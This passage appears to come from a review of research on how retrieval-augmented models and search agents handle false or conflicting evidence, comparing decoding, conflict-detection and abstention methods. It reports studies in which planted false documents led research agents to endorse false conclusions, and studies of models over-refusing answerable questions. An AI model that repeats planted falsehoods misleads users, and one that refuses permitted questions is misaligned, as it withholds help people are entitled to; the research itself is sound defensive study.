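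The false document's place in the search results probably mattered little because the agent receives the whole list, whereas a person may read only the first few links. Xiao and Yu found large effects of order, but their documents gave two rival answers to the same question. Few real pages would mention a made-up software feature, even to deny it, so the false document had little direct competition wherever it appeared.

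The same reasoning may explain why extra documents had little effect. They all supported the same conclusion, so once an agent had accepted it from one document, the others added almost no new information. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent that Zhu and colleagues also tested, was more sensitive to the number of documents, endorsing the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. But the researchers had to supply these documents as local files, and an agent may reasonably give more weight to files that a user provides.

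The models could recognize the documents as false when judging them was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading, and three of those models later ran the research agents. The agents therefore failed largely because they didn't check, or didn't use what a check would have shown. An instruction to verify important claims reduced DeerFlow's failure rate from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

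The framework also affected how often the model received a false document. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved at least one false document in 94% of tasks, and WebThinker did so in 72%. This explains most of the gap between their failure rates of 76% and 55%. With the other two models, the differences between the frameworks weren't statistically significant.

### Different agents, different mistakes

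Some failures start with how the agent searches rather than with a false page. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 read complete runs on 100 BrowseComp tasks and label their faults. The most common fault was an ineffective query, often one that was too vague or barely changed from the last. It appeared in 47 runs by MiroThinker-30B and 41 by GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also stopped too soon in 20 runs and relied on snippets without opening the page in another 20.

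The two models differed most on XBench-DS, a set of questions that take several rounds of searching. GPT-5-mini stopped searching too soon in 75 runs and answered 41% of the questions correctly, while MiroThinker stopped too soon in one run and answered 73% correctly. Searching for longer probably helped, but we can't tell how much by comparing two different models. GPT-5-mini also got at least 22% of its answers right in runs that GPT-5 had marked as faulty, so an agent can stop before it has enough evidence and still be right.

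Agents that wrote reports had other weaknesses. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, strayed from the user's request in 51 of 100 reports. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, rarely strayed but included claims without adequate support in 80 of its 100 reports. In 23 reports, it overlooked contradictions or relied too heavily on one source.

These labels are rough. On most of the question sets, the share of runs labeled fault-free was within a few percentage points of the share of correct answers, so GPT-5 may have looked for a fault mainly when an answer was wrong. A different judge might also have blamed a different step.

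Also, none of these studies tested current frontier models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and older or smaller models, and the strongest models with usable results in Xiao and Yu's tests were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Xiao and Yu also tried Claude Fable 5, but its safety system blocked the invented search histories, and missing responses made its other results unreliable. The newer models may well search more carefully, but the large difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after a wrong guess suggests that developers would need to test each model separately.

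## Methods for weighing evidence and declining to answer

Any method for handling conflicting evidence depends on an assumption about which source to trust. Some methods favor the retrieved text, some check for a conflict before choosing a source, and some make the model abstain. No single assumption suits every question, even when the retrieved pages are equally reliable.

Suppose retrieved pages are right 95% of the time, and a model remembers a famous fact correctly 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that the page is right and the memory wrong is 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%. The chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.98, or 4.9%. So when exactly one of them is right, the page is the right one only 28% of the time. For an obscure fact that the model remembers correctly 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 97%. The model should therefore use its memory for the famous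 fact and the page for the obscure one.

### Amplifying the passage

Early language models often ignored the text in front of them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, describe a model that read that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and still answered "Two" when asked how many times it had won. Their remedy, *context-aware decoding*, runs the model twice for every token, once with the document and once without it, and combines the two logits:

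$$\ell_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(y \mid c, x) - \alpha\,\ell(y \mid x)$$

Here *y* is a possible next token, *c* is the document, and *x* is the question with the answer so far. The constant *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the document contradicts the model's memory.

If only two answers are in play, what matters is the gap between their logits. Let *g*<sub>with</sub> be the passage's answer minus the remembered answer when the model sees the passage, and *g*<sub>without</sub> the same gap when it doesn't. The formula then becomes

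$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{with}} + \alpha\,(g_{\text{with}} - g_{\text{without}})$$

One method measures how much a retrieved passage shifts the model's output, then shifts it further in the same direction. Suppose a passage correctly dates the opening of the Tarnholt Bridge to 1934, but the model would answer 1931 without it. If the passage makes 1934 more likely, the method raises that probability further.

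| | Logit of 1934 (passage) | Logit of 1931 (memory) | Probability of 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12% |
| With the passage | 2.5 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Context-aware decoding, *α* = 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 73% |

If the years are swapped, so that the passage wrongly gives 1931 and the model correctly remembers 1934, the numbers stay the same. The method then raises the probability of the false year from 38% to 73%, because it strengthens the passage's answer by the same amount whether that answer is true or false.

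The usual test can't reveal this problem because it counts answers that follow false passages as correct. Shi and colleagues used the name swaps of Longpre and colleagues and marked an answer correct if it repeated the substituted name. By that standard, context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. If the swapped names had been real mistakes on a web page, each additional "correct" answer would have been a faithful error. But the method also raised LLaMA-30B's score on unaltered passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%.

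Context-aware decoding can make an answer less likely even when the passage and the model's memory agree on it. Suppose both give 1934, but the passage also mentions the repainting in 1962. Without the passage, 1934 has a logit of 5 and 1962 a logit of −1. With it, the logits are 6 and 3, so 1934 still has a probability of 95%. But the passage raised the logit for 1962 by 4 and the logit for 1934 by only 1, so with *α* = 1, context-aware decoding gives both years a logit of 7, and the model is equally likely to give either.

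In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) measured this kind of damage in six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With context-aware decoding, the models got wrong 7.1% of the questions they had answered correctly from ordinary, accurate passages. With the paper's own method, the figure was 3.7%. On passages that contradict the model's memory, the new method gained 7.2 points and context-aware decoding gained 7.8. The new method compares the full prompt with two altered versions. The first tells the model to ignore the passage, and the second substitutes an unrelated passage. This takes three runs of the model per token instead of two.

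### Choosing where to intervene

Most tokens in an answer don't need any adjustment. A model that writes "The bridge opened in 1934" has a conflict to settle only at the year. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, therefore recalculate the strength of the contrast for each token *t*:

$$\alpha_t = \max\bigl(0.1,\; 1.5\,(0.5\,O_t + 0.3\,S_t + 0.2\,N_t)\bigr)$$

*O* measures how much the passage changes the model's next-token probabilities, and *S* measures how much it changes the internal representations across all layers. *N* measures how much the prediction changes between the middle layer and the last. In Llama 3 8B, the average strength was 0.84 on answer tokens and 0.25 on function words such as "the".

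On the swapped passages, this model gave the passage's answer 70.2% of the time with ordinary decoding, 81.6% with context-aware decoding and 88.2% with FIDES. In another test, Yu and colleagues made half of the retrieved documents irrelevant. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points with FIDES, compared with 12.8 with ordinary decoding and 14.1 with context-aware decoding.

Yu and colleagues state that FIDES can faithfully follow wrong evidence. None of the three signals measures whether the passage is true, and FIDES intervenes most strongly where the passage and the model's memory differ most. On the questions with the largest differences, it raised the rate of following the passage by 20 points over ordinary decoding. The danger is greatest for well-known facts, because a passage that contradicts a very strong memory produces a large difference and, by the calculation at the start of this section,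 is also the most likely to be wrong.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, adjust the model's memory instead of its output. They multiply what each feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream by a factor *a*, which a small trained module chooses for each layer and token:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + a \cdot \text{FFN}(h)$$

SPARK adjusts the strength of a layer with a factor that starts at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Values below 1 weaken the layer and values above 1 strengthen it, so SPARK could in principle rely more on the model's memory when the retrieved passages are poor. Its modules add about 0.01% more parameters, and the rest of the model stays frozen. Li and colleagues report gains of up to 3.49% over competing methods on standard RAG tasks.

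SPARK's reward compares each response with a reference answer, so whether it learns to judge evidence well depends on its training data. If the reference answers always match the passages, the reward does not train the modules to recognize when a passage is wrong. Feed-forward layers also do more than store facts, so weakening them may affect how the model processes the passage.

FIDES and SPARK both need access to a model's internals, so only a closed model's developers can use them on it. They also address a failure that newer models may have less often, which is ignoring the retrieved passage. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a lone false sentence more than 98% of the time by default. Pushing such a model further towards the passage would help little. It makes more sense when a model answers from a company handbook or a contract, where the document is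 authoritative.

### FaithfulRAG

A model can follow a passage and still misread it. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors where the model kept its own answer despite the passage from errors where it took the wrong answer from the passage. On one set of questions, a decoding method that favors the passage cut the rate at which the model wrongly kept its own answer from 13.6% to 7.3%, but misreading rose from 5.2% to 14.3%, so the combined error rate rose from 18.8% to 21.6%.

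The pattern held across two sets of questions and two kinds of remedy, prompting and decoding. On average, the first type of error fell by 6.4 points and the second rose by about 6.7. (Zhang and colleagues print these averages the other way round, but their individual figures give this result.)

FaithfulRAG tries to avoid the trade by having the model set out what it knows before it reads. It works as follows:

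1. The model lists the knowledge that the question requires, writes a short background text from memory, and extracts individual facts from that text.
2. Software splits the retrieved text into chunks and selects those most similar in meaning to the model's facts.
3. The model answers from the selected chunks and judges whether they were enough. If not, it adds material from the full text and reasons through the question again.

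The model might write, for example, that the Tarnholt Bridge opened in 1931. The software would use that statement to find the sentence about the opening, even if that sentence gives 1934, because both are about the same event. The model would then have both years in its context.

With Llama 3.1 8B, FaithfulRAG raised accuracy on four sets of questions by 12 to 17 points over ordinary RAG. Context-aware decoding raised it by at most 5 points and lowered it by 5 on a set about recent news. With Qwen2.5-7B, FaithfulRAG's advantage was smaller, and it fell slightly behind context-aware decoding on one set.

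The scores again partly measure how well the model follows the passage, even when the passage is wrong. In FaithEval, one of the sets, the passage supports a false option, and that option counts as correct. The method also makes at least four model calls per question, and it searches for the right chunk using facts the model generates from memory. If the model confuses the Tarnholt Bridge with another bridge, those facts may lead the search to the wrong part of the page.

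### Detecting the conflict first

A system that knows a conflict exists doesn't have to favor the same source every time. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, built such a system, called Transparent Conflict Resolution. It gives the model three numbers along with the retrieved text:

- **Topic.** One encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, scores whether two texts are about the same thing. Ye and colleagues trained it to place "The bridge opened in 1934" near "The bridge opened in 1931".
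- **Agreement.** A second encoder scores whether the texts make the same claim. It learned to place those two sentences far apart.
- **Memory.** A third score estimates whether the model could answer the question without any retrieved text.

A small network converts these scores into vectors that the model processes before the question, just as it processes words. The system increases the number of parameters by 0.3%.

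Compared with prompting alone, the method improved the models' ability to fill gaps in their knowledge from the retrieved text by 21.4 percentage points and reduced the rate at which misleading text overrode what they knew by 29.3 points. Improvement on both measures is better evidence of good judgement than a high score on swapped names, because a model that trusted every passage would do well at filling gaps but badly at resisting misleading text.

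The system's encoders were trained on pairs of statements, but in use they compare a passage with a question. A question like "When did the bridge open?" contains no year for a passage to contradict, so it is hard to say what the agreement score means. The scores are also "transparent" only to developers, since the user still receives an ordinary answer.

Ye and colleagues derive a limit on how many extra errors bad retrieval can cause in a system of this kind. Let *ρ* be the share of questions with bad retrieved text, *m* the share of those that the detector misses, *f* its rate of false alarms, and *β* the error rate after a warning. The increase in the error rate is then at most

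$$\rho m + \beta\,\bigl[\rho(1-m) + (1-\rho)f\bigr]$$

Suppose a quarter of questions have bad text, the detector misses 20% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest, and the model errs 10% of the time after a warning. The limit is 7.4 percentage points, and the missed conflicts account for 5 of them. A developer would therefore do best to reduce missed conflicts, even if that causes some more false alarms. The formula assumes these rates are the same for every question, which is unlikely, because a subtle error is harder to detect than an absurd one.

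Another approach is to describe the conflict in writing before answering. *Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) describes a system that asks the main model for several different answers from memory, removes irrelevant material from the retrieved text, and has a second, smaller model report on any contradictions. The main model then answers using all of this. On one set of questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.9% with this system, compared with 40.3% with ordinary RAG.

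The conflict report accounts for little of that gain, since the system still scored 60.3% without it. According to the paper, every stage contributes, and the score was 24 points lower without the cleaning step. But the scores without that step are identical to those with no retrieval at all, on all three sets of questions and for both models compared. That version seems to have discarded the retrieved text altogether, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of cleaning. Repeatedly asking a model for a *different* answer could also produce rival answers that the model had no basis for.

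### Turning disagreement into a decision

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, go further and let the amount of disagreement decide what kind of answer the user gets. A small model reads each page and gives every candidate answer an evidence score of zero or more. If there are *M* candidates and *e<sub>j</sub>* is the score for candidate *j*, the page's belief in that candidate and its remaining ignorance are

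$$b_j = \frac{e_j}{M + \sum_i e_i}, \qquad u = \frac{M}{M + \sum_i e_i}$$

An irrelevant page scores 0 for every candidate answer, so its ignorance is 1. If a page scores 8 for 1934 and 0 for 1931, the only other candidate, the belief assigned to 1934 is 0.8 and the ignorance is 0.2.

The system then combines the pages two at a time. The conflict *K* between two pages is the total of all products of beliefs in different answers. The combined uncertainty is

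$$U = u_1 u_2 + \lambda K$$

where *λ* is 0.6, so 60% of the conflict becomes uncertainty. The rest of the belief goes to the candidates in proportion to the support that the pages can jointly give them. If *U* ends below 0.35, the model answers directly. Between 0.35 and 0.65 it explains that the sources disagree, and at 0.65 or above it abstains.

If two pages both give 1934, *K* is zero and *U* is 0.04, so the user gets a direct answer. If one gives 1934 and the other 1931, *K* is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and *U* is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 ≈ 0.42, so the answer gives both years.

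With a third page, the result depends on the order of the pages. Suppose two pages give 1934 and one gives 1931, all equally strongly. If the page giving 1931 comes last, *U* is 0.47 and the model reports the disagreement. If it comes first or second, *U* is only 0.22 and the model answers 1934 without mentioning the other date. The search engine's ranking may therefore determine which response the user gets.

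Hossain and colleagues tested EvidentialRAG on 1,000 questions for which the supplied text contradicts the answer the model learned in training. They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained at least one claim that neither the evidence nor the reference answer supported. The hallucination rate was 72.1% with ordinary RAG, 49.2% with the best rival method and 38.5% with EvidentialRAG.

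The result is also a little puzzling, because the formula compares the pages only with one another. If the pages agree and only the model's memory differs, *K* is zero and the system answers directly. The improvement may come more from the summary of evidence that the model receives than from the measure of conflict.

A second test, on questions with ambiguous or contradictory search results, fits the design better. Hallucination fell from 68.4% with ordinary RAG to 34.8%, and abstention rose from 5.2% to 39.2%. When Hossain and colleagues kept the evidence scores but removed the choice between answering, explaining and abstaining, hallucination rose to 54.1%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from letting the model explain or abstain instead of picking a side. But looser thresholds cut abstention to 28.4% and also reduced hallucination slightly, to 32.1%, so more abstention doesn't always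 mean less hallucination.

EvidentialRAG takes about 1.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. It also treats every page as equally reliable and independent, so if three travel sites copied the year 1931 from one another, it would assign almost no uncertainty to that answer.

### Telling a model to abstain

A developer can also tell the model not to answer without good evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested such instructions on three small open models. When the passages lacked the answer, the instructed models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one passage contained a plausible false answer, they answered 41.6%, compared with 58.2% without the instruction. Asking them to reason about the evidence before answering lowered the rate only to 37.8%.

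Across all versions of the test, the models gave 2,350 answers after reading a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted error, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right. The last figure exaggerates how easily the passages misled the models, because the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly without any passages.

The instruction fails because a false passage still counts as sufficient context, a weakness that selective generation shares.

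The same paper tested a method in which the model answers once with the passages and once from memory. The system abstains if the two answers differ and the model is at least 50% confident in the one from memory. This cut the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3%. But with good passages, the share they answered fell from 79.3% to 33.4%, and the method discarded about half of the correct answers.

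Suppose 50 questions in 1,000 come with a misleading passage and the rest with good ones. The check would prevent about 14 answers based on misleading passages, but also about 436 based on good ones. It rejects a passage that conflicts with the model's memory, even though correcting that memory is often the reason to search. A search agent told to verify its answer can do better by looking for another source.

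### Declining questions the model could answer

Models can also fail by being too cautious. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues first tested what models knew by having them answer each question repeatedly without documents. They then measured *over-refusal*, the share of questions that a model should be able to answer but declines.

With no documents, or with one useful document and nine irrelevant ones, Qwen2.5-7B never declined a question that it should have been able to answer. With ten irrelevant documents, it declined 35.5% of such questions.

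Zhou and colleagues then trained several versions of the model. The table shows how each version performed with ten irrelevant documents. The last column counts right answers and justified refusals together.

| Training | Over-refusal | Brier score (lower is better) | Right answers and justified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 0.325 | 29.0% |
| Refuse questions that it used to get wrong, without documents | 67.8% | 0.408 | 45.7% |
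| The same, but with irrelevant documents in the prompt | 27.0% | 0.216 | 62.0% |
| Always answer, with useful and irrelevant documents | 0.0% | 0.189 | 43.0% |

Better refusal did not ensure better calibration. The version in the second row handled more questions properly than the untrained model but had the worst calibration. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would pick the version in the last row, which had the best calibration but answered every question and was wrong more often than right.

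The training in the third row worked best here, but it also made the model more likely to refuse questions it could have answered from the documents. When one document contained the answer, the trained model handled 78.7% of questions properly, compared with 86.3% for the untrained one.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require choosing between caution and knowledge in advance. The system measures the model's uncertainty without documents and how much the documents change it. If the uncertainty without documents is low, the system uses the model's own answer. It may refuse only if neither the model's own knowledge nor the documents seem to supply the answer. Combined with the training in the third row, this method reduced over-refusal to 17.6% and raised the share of properly handled questions to 72.9%.

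The main comparison behind these figures used only irrelevant documents. A convincing false document might well make the model more certain, and the system would then treat it as useful. The method also depends on good estimates of uncertainty. Training that rewards calibrated confidence might improve these estimates.

The two studies score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose a model knows when the Tarnholt Bridge opened, but receives five irrelevant pages and abstains. That is a success in the test of instructions, where the model was told to answer only from the passages, but a failure in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The right verdict depends on the assistant's purpose. A tool that answers from a hospital's own records should abstain, whereas a general assistant should give the year and say that it comes from memory.

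### Costs and failures compared

The costs below come on top of ordinary RAG.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Cost | When it backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | The model ignores the passage | A second run of the model for every token | The passage is false, or raises a wrong answer more than the right one |
| FIDES | The same, with less effect on harmless tokens | Slightly more than a second run, and access to internals | A false passage contradicts a well-known fact |
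| SPARK | Memory interferes with the passage | Extra training and access to internals | The training data never reward distrust of a passage |
| FaithfulRAG | The model follows the passage but misreads it | At least three more model calls | The model's own facts lead it to the wrong part of the text |
| Transparent Conflict Resolution | The model trusts bad text or neglects good text | Extra training and 0.3% more parameters | The detector misses the conflict |
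| EvidentialRAG | The model hides a disagreement between pages | About 70% more time | Several pages copy the same error |
| Instruction to abstain | The model guesses when the answer is missing | Some lost answers | A false passage seems sufficient, or the model knows the answer itself |
| Check against memory | The model repeats a false passage | A second answer, and about half of the right answers lost | The passage is right and the memory wrong |
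| Refusal based on two uncertainty estimates | The model declines questions that it could answer | Repeated answers with and without documents | A false document makes the model more certain |
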